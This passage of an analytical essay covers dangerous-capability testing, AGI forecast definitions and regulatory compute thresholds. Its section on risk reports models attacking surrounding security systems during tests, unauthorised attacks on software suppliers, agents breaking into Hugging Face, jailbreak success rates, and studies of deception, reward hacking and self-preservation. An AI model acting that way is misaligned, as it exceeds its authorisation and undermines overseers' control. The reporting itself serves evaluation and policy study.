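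A model failing a capability test proves much less than a model passing one, so developers can act as soon as they cannot rule out a dangerous ability, without waiting for proof that the model has it. OpenAI did this with Astra in August, more than three weeks before the company reached its final verdict.

Developers who restrict a model whenever they cannot rule out that it is dangerous will sometimes restrict one that is not. As models improve, developers may be unable to rule out danger for almost any of them. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every clearly stronger model, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This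 is a reasonable approach because the precaution no longer depends on an uncertain measurement.

### Ability is only part of risk

Critics of capability thresholds also point out that a dangerous ability may never lead to harm. Whether it does depends on who can use the model, which safeguards are in place and how the model tends to behave without supervision.

Carlsmith's work is a good illustration. In the original version of his report, he estimated the chance of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 by multiplying the probabilities of six steps, each on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

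0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The first number is the probability that it becomes possible and affordable to build systems with the three properties. The others are the probabilities that people have strong incentives to build them, that safe versions are much harder to make, that some systems seek power, that they succeed in taking it from humanity, and that this would be a catastrophe. If the first number rose to 100% and the others stayed the same, the total would rise only from about 5% to 8%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but the argument has the same structure.

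Recent attacks also show that harm can increase even when AI gives attackers no new abilities. In November, the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks that used AI. But according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models, and their tools gave them nothing beyond what a typical attacker already had. The rise seems to have come mainly from wide access to ordinary abilities, which made attacks faster and cheaper, so monitoring only the strongest models would have missed it.

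Safeguards also affect risk, but they are hard to summarise in one figure. On OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get round its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a nearly 60% chance of getting through at least once. For this reason, OpenAI relies on further layers, including software that screens requests and stricter limits for suspicious accounts.

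The model's own tendencies are the hardest part to measure. OpenAI based a test on the Hugging Face incident, giving models the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra, the more capable model, never did. Four weeks later, AISI published simulations in which Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Both results may be accurate for their own test, but then neither measures Astra's general tendency to stay within its instructions.

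In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated the quality of the evidence from 19 studies of eight properties an AI might need to escape human control. Three of the researchers separately judged whether each study measured the property it named, whether it covered the whole property and whether its findings would hold outside the experiment.

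| Property | Judgement |
|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (scoring well by cheating) | Weakly plausible |
| Agency | Weakly plausible |
| Pursuing the wrong goal in new situations | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative, because two studies disagree |
| Situational awareness | Weakly implausible |

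"Weakly plausible" means that studies found signs of the property but have serious limitations. It describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. None of the 19 studies did well on whether the findings would hold outside the experiment. Generous scoring could change the verdict on situational awareness to "weakly plausible", and strict scoring could change it to "highly implausible".

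The models in these studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the table is a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 can do. The problem with the methods will probably last longer because, as Uuk and colleagues note, a fully realistic test of the most dangerous properties may be impossible to run responsibly. For example, nobody should release a model onto the open internet to see whether it can spread. Evidence about loss of control may therefore always look weaker than evidence about hacking, even if the danger is as great.

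Defenders of capability thresholds can accept nearly all of this. They need only claim that a model without the abilities needed to cause a harm can't cause it, whatever its tendencies and however poor the safeguards. A developer who can show that the model lacks one of those abilities doesn't have to settle the more difficult questions of how it tends to behave and whether its safeguards work.

METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that much of the case for safety still rests on the limits of what models can do. Anthropic's August report argues that its models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, that they are probably not severely misaligned (pursuing harmful aims of their own), and that the company would probably catch much of the harm if they were. In October, METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Its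 best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low. METR based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to the safeguards and to the training meant to make the models behave well.

METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

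The case for releasing a model therefore depends mostly on the argument that its abilities are limited, which becomes weaker as models become more capable. OpenAI can no longer use this argument for cyberattack. Once a model has crossed the threshold, further tests of its hacking skill add little to the case for or against release. The decision then depends on evidence about the model's tendencies and safeguards, and the tests of these are the least reliable.

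## How much do forecasts depend on the definition?

Evaluators can test existing models, but governments and companies also have to plan for models that nobody has built yet, so they use forecasts. These forecasts depend heavily on how people define the event they are predicting. Changing the wording can move the expected date by decades, even when both wordings seem to describe the same event.

### Every task or every job

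The best-known example comes from the survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers who had recently published at six leading venues.

Some respondents forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which means that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast full automation of labour, which comes "when all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation is fully automatable "when unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human ...". Both groups were told to consider what was feasible, not what people would adopt, and to ignore advantages that come simply from being human, such as being acceptable on a jury.

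Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The table gives the year by which the averaged curve reaches 50%, along with the results of two earlier surveys.

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 69-year gap in the 2023 survey is puzzling, because a job is either one complicated task or a collection of tasks. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see why any job would take another 69 years to automate.

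Grace and colleagues don't know the reason but suggest several possibilities. Respondents may have reacted to the words alone, or they may not think of jobs as bundles of tasks. The two groups were also prepared differently. People forecasting HLMI had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those forecasting full automation did not, but they had first estimated automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated.

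The assumption about science can hardly explain a 69-year difference, unless respondents thought a disaster would probably interrupt research for much of the century. The preparatory questions seem a more likely cause, since people who have just tried to think of the hardest job to automate will tend to pick a later date. But the survey results can't confirm this, because the wording and the preparation changed together.

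Respondents who read the same definition also gave different answers depending on how the question was asked. Half of them named the years by which they thought HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, and their combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years. The other half estimated the chance of HLMI arriving within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and their combined forecast reached 50% after 34 years. The published date of 2047 combines the two forecasts.

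These answers, including the 2047 forecast, are also more than three years old. Researchers gave them in the year after ChatGPT came out. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report published in early 2026 by the research organisation RAND, still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one. The survey in Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) can look newer because the paper appeared in an online archive in August 2025, but its experts answered in 2012 and 2013.

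### Two questions with four conditions each

The forecasting website Metaculus tries to avoid such ambiguity with resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding when a question has an answer and what the answer is. It has two popular questions about AGI, each with four conditions. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) is the easier one, and the other asks about the first "general" AI system.

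| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Equivalent to the Loebner Prize's award for text conversation | Two hours with text, images and audio |
| Language or knowledge | Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can tell what a pronoun refers to | At least 90% on average on a large set of questions from many fields |
| School or work | As good as the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages | At least 90% on coding problems from a set called APPS |
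| Learning or dexterity | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from instructions, using a robot |

The conditions for general AI come from a March 2026 copy of the question in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* and from a prediction market's version, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The two-hour Turing test is adversarial, meaning the judges are told to ask difficult questions and expose the machine. One successful demonstration is enough if Metaculus's administrators think the test was well designed.

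Some people think AI has nearly met the easier definition. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) describes a February 2026 post by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. Mollick counted three of the four conditions as met, with GPT-4.5 passing the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 the SAT, which left only the video game.

This count is generous because the question is about one system, and Mollick's successes came from three models. A newer model could probably repeat all of them, but someone would have to show it. The Turing test result is also open to dispute. GPT-4.5 passed when the judges were Jones and Bergen's students and paid volunteers, who mostly made small talk, but judges in past Loebner contests asked Winograd questions, as Metaculus's administrators have pointed out. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that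 this condition is the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one.

Leading models have met the knowledge condition for general AI since 2024. The robot condition seems furthest from what language models do.

A condition can also stay unmet for reasons that have little to do with ability. The SAT condition allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, and developers rarely publish enough to prove that. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a chemical weapon reveals that it is an AI in a Turing test, however capable it is. Both questions also require that somebody has "devised, tested, and publicly announced" the system, so a developer has to consider it worthwhile to test a modern AI on a video game from the 1980s. The forecasts therefore combine a prediction about AI with one about what developers will choose to do.

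Around the end of October 2025, the median forecast was 17 October 2027 for weakly general AI and June 2033 for general AI. By mid-2026, the Metaculus medians were 3 September 2027 and 8 November 2030, respectively. The forecast for general AI had moved more than two and a half years earlier, while the forecast for weakly general AI had moved only six weeks. One possible reason is that the date for weakly general AI now depends mostly on when somebody runs the remaining tests, so faster progress has little effect on it. The forecasters were also far from certain, with the middle half of the probability for general AI running from March 2028 to October 2036.

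One hard condition can determine the answer to a joint question. Suppose that by a certain date, three conditions each have a 90% chance and the fourth has a 30% chance. The chance of meeting all four can't be higher than the chance of meeting the hardest one, so it is at most 30%. If the conditions are independent, it is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 ≈ 22%

The total would rise only to 30% if the three easier conditions became certain, but to about 44% if the chance of the hardest condition doubled to 60%. For a forecaster with these views, the total depends mostly on the hardest condition.

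The robot may well have this effect on the question about general AI. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) covers only a similar conversation test. The test lasts at least two hours, and the judges and human witnesses must all be AI experts. The machine passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the human witnesses. The median forecast for this question in 2025 was March 2029, about four years earlier than the October 2025 median for general AI. Different people answered the two questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that something other than conversation made the forecast for general AI later.

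An AI doesn't need to be able to build a model car to break into a power company. A government that used this question to anticipate cyberattacks could spend years waiting for a robot when AI was already able to carry out the attacks.

### The same experts on abilities and effects

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included questions about both AI's effects and its abilities. The institute published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

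For effects, the panel used the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact on society. These are the average chances that the panel gave AI of being at each of the top levels in 2040:

| Level | Example | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, technology of the century | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9, technology of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
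| 10, technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

Experts and superforecasters had both raised their estimates since the panel's first wave in mid-2025. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The public's average rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25.

The institute defined AGI by its abilities, as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The institute asked when more than half the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050.

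The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. An expert with these median views would give AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, if we draw a straight line between the median dates for a 50% conditional chance (2050) and a 75% conditional chance (2065).

The experts' answers about abilities are also hard to reconcile with their answers about effects. On average they gave a 35% chance that AI would matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040, but the median answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Part of the gap may arise from comparing an average with medians. Otherwise, many experts must either think AI could change the world as much as farming did before it can do most office work at a professional level, or have read "technology of the millennium" loosely. A loose reading seems quite likely, because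 the scale has no test for deciding which level AI has reached.

### A vote share is not a probability

An earlier question to the same panel caused a dispute about wording. In the first wave, panel members read scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. They predicted what percentage of the panel would, at that time, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, presented the average answer for rapid progress as "a 23% chance" of that scenario.

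Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one expert answers 30% because they are almost certain that AI in 2030 will fall between the moderate and rapid scenarios, and that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid". A second expert thinks there is a 30% chance of progress so fast that everybody will choose "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. The second expert could answer 30%, the average outcome, or 0%, the most likely one. Readers can't tell from the answers alone which kind of expert gave them.

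Connacher Murphy, who helped write the institute's report, replied that the method lets forecasters earn rewards for accuracy on a question with no objective answer. Murphy defended the question but agreed that the results needed clearer wording. By 2 December 2025, the institute had changed the report and the launch post to say that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will say that AI progress most closely matches the rapid scenario.

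The correction did not address Bouchard's other objection, that even the slow scenario contained a lot of progress. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. No scenario described AI stagnating, and Bouchard thinks this may have pushed people towards higher estimates. Murphy answered that "best match" also covers slower progress, and that some panel members thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. They could both be right, because people can understand that the lowest option includes stagnation and still take its description as a guide to what is normal.

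Wording can have large effects. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey by the same institute about the probability of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of a lightning strike. Murphy pointed out that very small probabilities are hard to elicit, so this case may exaggerate the effect of wording on ordinary questions.

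### What would follow if AI research sped up?

Forecasters can also separate their disagreements by assuming one event has happened and asking what comes next. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in a 2025 pilot with eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters.

To define faster progress, they used "effective compute", which counts both additional computing and better methods. If a new model uses twice the computing, and its methods need only half as much computing for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. The participants estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be a threefold acceleration. Anthropic's threshold for AI research uses almost the same baseline but requires only a twofold acceleration.

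The participants also estimated the chances of extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, or world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The table gives the median answers.

| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration | 20% | 8% |
| Threefold acceleration, if AI beats human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |
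| Each of four extreme events | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

The two groups almost agreed about acceleration under the assumption about month-long projects, mainly because the superforecasters changed their estimates. A very good result on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, would have given both groups little new information, since many of them already expected it by 2027. A test of longer projects could therefore settle much of their disagreement.

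No such test would settle their disagreement about the effects on society. Both groups raised their estimates when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap between them remained. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. The superforecasters were split on this and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent most upheaval. METR and the institute worked hard on the definitions but still saw signs that participants interpreted them differently. The exact figures mean little because there were only 18 participants, who sometimes disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

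### Capability, deployment and transformation

Sarma and colleagues at RAND argue that forecasters often misunderstand each other because they have different stages in mind. Capability means that AI can do something, deployment means that people use it to do that thing, and societal transformation means that society has changed as a result. For example, an AI might pass every test of bookkeeping in 2028, most firms might give it their accounts by 2035, and the profession might have largely disappeared by 2045. Three forecasters who all expect this sequence could each give a different one of these years for "AI replacing bookkeepers".

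HLMI and the Metaculus questions are about capability. The panel's definition of AGI is mostly about capability too, but it also requires a product people can buy at a limited price. The Technological Richter Scale is about transformation.

Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both milestones, so the 69-year gap doesn't come from a definition that required adoption for one of them. Some respondents may have misread the definition and considered adoption anyway. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which shows how easily a summary can change a definition. They state that language models drafted most of their text and that researchers checked and revised it.

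More importantly, they found that definitions account for only part of the disagreement. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions about when advanced AI will arrive and how risky it is. They differ about whether current methods will keep working, how quickly AI would improve once it does the research, and how quickly society would change. METR's pilot and the economists' growth forecasts both support this, since participants disagreed about effects even after assuming the same progress. A better definition helps people identify what they disagree about, but it may not reduce how strongly they disagree.

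### What makes a target forecastable

In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his annual *State of AI Report* with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), points out that Benaich gave no definition. This is odd because Benaich grades his own predictions strictly every year. Of his ten predictions from the previous year, he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. He holds that a prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them, but nobody can apply that rule to "AGI 2027" because it has no stated conditions.

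A forecastable target therefore needs clear resolution criteria, so that people who disagree about AI will still agree on whether the event has happened. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster grades their own predictions for the year. The prediction that AI would solve the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad was easy to grade because several systems got perfect scores in July. A prediction about AI making a good game from a one-paragraph prompt was much harder to grade, because people who show such games online have often given the AI more help than that.

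A measurable trend also helps, because forecasters can extend it and soon find out if they are wrong, whereas they can't check a forecast of HLMI so quickly. When the LEAP panel's eighth wave began, the longest 80% time horizon METR had measured was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos.

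Trends can also run out or become hard to extend. METR's tasks are now too short for the strongest models. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts an "automated coder", AI that can do an AI company's coding in place of its staff. Its preferred method now uses the speed-up that AI gives to software engineers at leading AI companies rather than the time horizon, because different assumptions about how the time-horizon trend bends give vastly different dates. The part of the speed-up above 1 doubles at an estimated rate. If engineers now worked 1.5 times as fast and the extra 0.5 doubled every six months, they would work twice as fast after six months, three times as fast after a year and five times as fast after 18 months. The forecast then depends on how large a speed-up an automated coder would provide, which is a matter of judgement.

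The target should also come early enough that people can still act once AI reaches it. World economic growth has a clear definition and centuries of data, but it may change only after the danger has arrived.

Finally, a target should be linked to a decision. Sarma and colleagues observe that officials learn little from a 20% chance of some event if they don't know how their choices would change that chance. They suggest naming developments that would make planners reconsider their assumptions, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks without help, or automating more than half of AI research. A forecast of either would give planners a date to prepare for, though the second would first require a much better measure of the share of research that AI has automated.

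Some kinds of definition meet these four requirements better than others. The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence above and on how the measures have performed.

| Target | Clear resolution | Measurable trend | Lead time | Link to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation: a long adversarial Turing test | Fair | Fair | Poor, except for impersonation | Poor, except for impersonation |
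| Broad capability: HLMI or full automation of labour | Poor | Poor | Poor | Fair |
| Several capabilities at once: Metaculus's general AI | Fair | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Graded capability: METR's time horizon | Good | Good until the tasks run out | Fair | Fair |
| Dangerous capability: taking over a defended network | Good if the test is fixed in advance | Fair | Good | Good |
| Impact: world output growing by 30% a year | Good | Good | Poor | Fair |
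| Impact: a level on the Technological Richter Scale | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |

HLMI rates poorly on resolution because nobody could check every task, and on lead time because AI could become very dangerous long before it can do the last task. It still has some link to decisions, since a government that expects HLMI in 2035 would plan schools and pensions differently from one that expects it in 2100.

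Tests of dangerous capabilities do well overall, but their results can change abruptly. GPT-5.6 Sol never took over AISI's hardest practice network, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished. A forecaster who looked only at completed takeovers would have seen the success rate stay at zero and then jump to 100%. Recording how many steps of the attack each model completed could show progress earlier.

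Forecasts can be wrong even when their targets are good. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. AI experts had underestimated it, and superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. The leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, since things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18. For the panel's fourth wave, in late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* similarly found that models had done better on benchmarks than most forecasters had expected.

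Forecasters also sometimes overestimate progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes forecasts for SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark on which the best score had been 72%. Many people expected nearly 90% by the end of the year, but the best models reached only about 80%.

Epoch AI also found that people who expect AGI soon had predicted such measurable targets about as accurately as people who expect it much later. A forecaster's record on benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of how accurate their date for AGI is.

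## Which definitions work as thresholds in policy and law?

Many countries forbid people to drive with more than 0.05% alcohol in their blood. Lawmakers care about bad driving, but they chose a proxy for it. Police can measure blood alcohol before anybody crashes, a driver can't lower it by concentrating hard, and it means the same thing every year. Some people drive well at 0.06% and others are dangerous at 0.04%, but most of the public accepts these mistakes.

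A threshold for AI must be possible to check before the harm occurs. It should be hard for developers to get under it without making their models safer. It must also be stable enough that a law drafted today still makes sense in a few years, and it must avoid too many false alarms (safe models above the threshold) and misses (dangerous models below it). How many false alarms are tolerable depends on the duty. More are tolerable if developers only have to fill in a form, which takes an afternoon, than if they have to withdraw a product, which may put them out of business.

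### The EU's "high-impact capabilities"

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models "according to their capabilities" (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). Its strictest rules for these models apply to those with "systemic risk", which IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.

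A definition that covers only models matching the most advanced ones is awkward for anyone concerned with severe harm, because it compares models with each other. Suppose a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, and three much better models come out the following year. The older model no longer meets the definition, but it can still help make the weapon.

Regulators also couldn't tell from the definition alone which models qualify, so the Act adds a number. Under Article 51, in the wording on ai-act-law.eu, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. This total is the model's training compute. A common way to estimate it is

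training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the words and fragments of words in the training text. Meta trained LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models in Jones and Bergen's Turing tests, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the EU's threshold.

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Crossing the threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk, which a developer can contest by showing that the model's capabilities pose no such risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

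The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the criteria, which include the model's size, data, compute, test results, autonomy, access to tools, and reach. The Commission presumes that reach is high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The EU therefore uses both capability and impact, with compute as a shortcut.

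Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. But IAPP points out that the Act excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before they put them on the market. Models can cause harm in that phase too, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test.

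### Compute and revenue in California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Legislators amended the New York law in 2026 to bring its definitions close to California's.

| | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^25 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Annual revenue | No threshold | Over $500 million for the strictest duties |
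| Harm that the duties concern | "Systemic risk" from high-impact capabilities | "Catastrophic risk": more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident |
| Route for models with less compute | The Commission can designate them | None |

Under California's law, an incident is catastrophic only if the model contributes to it by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user. The law covers risks from developing or storing a model as well as from releasing it, so it applies at earlier stages than the EU's.

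This definition of catastrophic risk combines dangerous capabilities with a measure of impact, and it sets out which dangers a developer's safety framework has to address. Compute determines which developers the law covers, and revenue determines which of those must publish a framework. So people can tell whether a company has to comply without first settling whether its model is dangerous.

Revenue is a fair measure of whether a company can afford lawyers and safety staff, but a poor measure of danger. A laboratory with $5 billion from investors and nothing to sell has no revenue. The laws also use revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose sales rose sharply in January 2027 would first count as large in January 2028.

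The thresholds are partly political. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set the harm threshold at 100 people dead or seriously injured, and covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training. The harm threshold was 50 people in 2026, but nothing about AI required the change.

### Compute as a first filter

The best argument for a compute threshold is that a regulator can have the paperwork before the model exists. According to Pinsent Masons, the Act's drafters reasoned that developers have to plan large training runs, so they should know before a model is finished whether it will cross the threshold. Compute also requires chips and electricity, which are expensive and hard to hide. A model can deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities, but that doesn't change how much compute was used to train it.

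Compute is easy to check, while a thorough test for dangerous capabilities takes experts weeks. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, ten of which are dangerous, and a thorough test costs $1 million. Testing them all would cost $1 billion. If a compute threshold picked out 40 models, including nine of the dangerous ones, testing those would cost $40 million. The developers of the other 31 would pay for a test they didn't need, but nobody would ban their models.

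The main argument against compute thresholds is that their miss rate will probably grow. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years, well under even the EU's threshold. Pinsent Masons discusses the Chinese company DeepSeek as a challenge to that threshold. By the usual estimate, DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold. The reasoning model it built on V3 came close to OpenAI's best released model in January 2025.

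Lawmakers expected this and, according to *Recital 111*, which explains the purpose of the rule, 10^25 is only an initial threshold. The European Commission should adjust it as methods and hardware improve, and supplement it with capability tests. But raising the threshold to avoid false alarms as models grow would miss more of the efficient models, and lowering it to catch those would include many harmless ones.

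Another objection, raised by Caputo (2025) in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, is that these laws assume models improve mainly through larger pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies were already turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer when somebody uses it. That extra reasoning adds nothing to the total compute used in training.

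Figures that OpenAI released in November 2026 suggest Caputo was right about that period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from later training and reasoning. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a regulator who stopped using it as a sign of progress in 2025 would have missed that improvement. California's law partly accounts for progress made after pretraining by also counting the compute used in later training.

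Finally, a model for designing bridges and one for attacking them can require the same amount of compute, so a compute threshold can't separate them. That is acceptable if exceeding the threshold only means that the model must be tested. But the threshold alone is a bad basis for banning a model above it or calling one below it safe.

### One model, eight thresholds

A hypothetical model called Picklock illustrates how much these choices matter. Its developer has twelve employees and annual revenue of $8 million. Picklock has 50 billion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, mostly code. Training took 3 × 10^24 operations and cost about $4 million. The model takes over a well-defended practice network in nine out of ten attempts, but it can't hold an ordinary conversation.

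Training ends in March, and the company starts selling access in September. In November, criminals steal a copy. The following February, they use it to shut down a hospital chain, which causes $2 billion of damage.

| Threshold | Does it catch Picklock? | When? |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a five-minute Turing test | No | – |
| EU compute: 10^25 operations | No, Picklock used 30% of that | – |
| California and New York compute: 10^26 operations | No, it used 3% | – |
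| Revenue: $500 million a year | No, the company earns 1.6% of that | – |
| EU designation by capability | Perhaps | September at the earliest |
| Dangerous capability: taking over a defended network without help | Yes, if somebody runs the test | March |
| Impact: $1 billion of damage in one incident | Yes | February, after the attack |
| Impact: world output growing by 30% a year | No | – |

A capability threshold works only for models that somebody has a reason to test. Only testing for a dangerous capability catches Picklock in time, but nobody has to do it. The thresholds in OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies bind only those companies, and the laws require testing mainly above a compute or revenue threshold that Picklock doesn't reach.

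The EU's power to designate models might not cover Picklock, because it applies only to general-purpose models, which under the Act must display "significant generality". Picklock's developer could argue that a program that can't respond to a greeting doesn't meet that definition. The Commission would also have to learn about the model and designate it within the two months between the first sale and the theft.

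Lawmakers could respond with a much lower compute threshold and a much lighter duty. For example, they could require a one-day automated hacking test for every model trained with more than 10^24 operations, and a full examination only for those that do well. This would catch Picklock in March. It would also slightly burden the developers of many harmless models, and the test would need updating as it became too easy or leaked into training data. A company that trained a translation model with 2 × 10^26 operations would benefit more from this system, since the present laws cover its model from the start even if the model can't find any security flaws.

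### The AGI clause as a threshold

For years, the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft used a threshold that had none of these qualities, and a lot of money depended on a disputed word.

In 2019, OpenAI needed more capital than a nonprofit could raise, so it let investors earn limited profits. Microsoft put in $1 billion that July and had committed a total of $13 billion by 2023. In return it got commercial rights to OpenAI's models, but OpenAI insisted that if its board declared the company had reached AGI, Microsoft would have no rights to the technology that followed. The contract didn't define AGI. According to 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) ("GPT-6 is already so strong, so why do we still refuse to call it AGI?"), the clause was meant to protect OpenAI's promise that AGI would benefit all of humanity.

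So OpenAI could end Microsoft's rights by declaring that AGI had arrived, even though AGI was undefined. This gave OpenAI a financial interest in declaring AGI early and Microsoft a financial interest in denying it for as long as possible.

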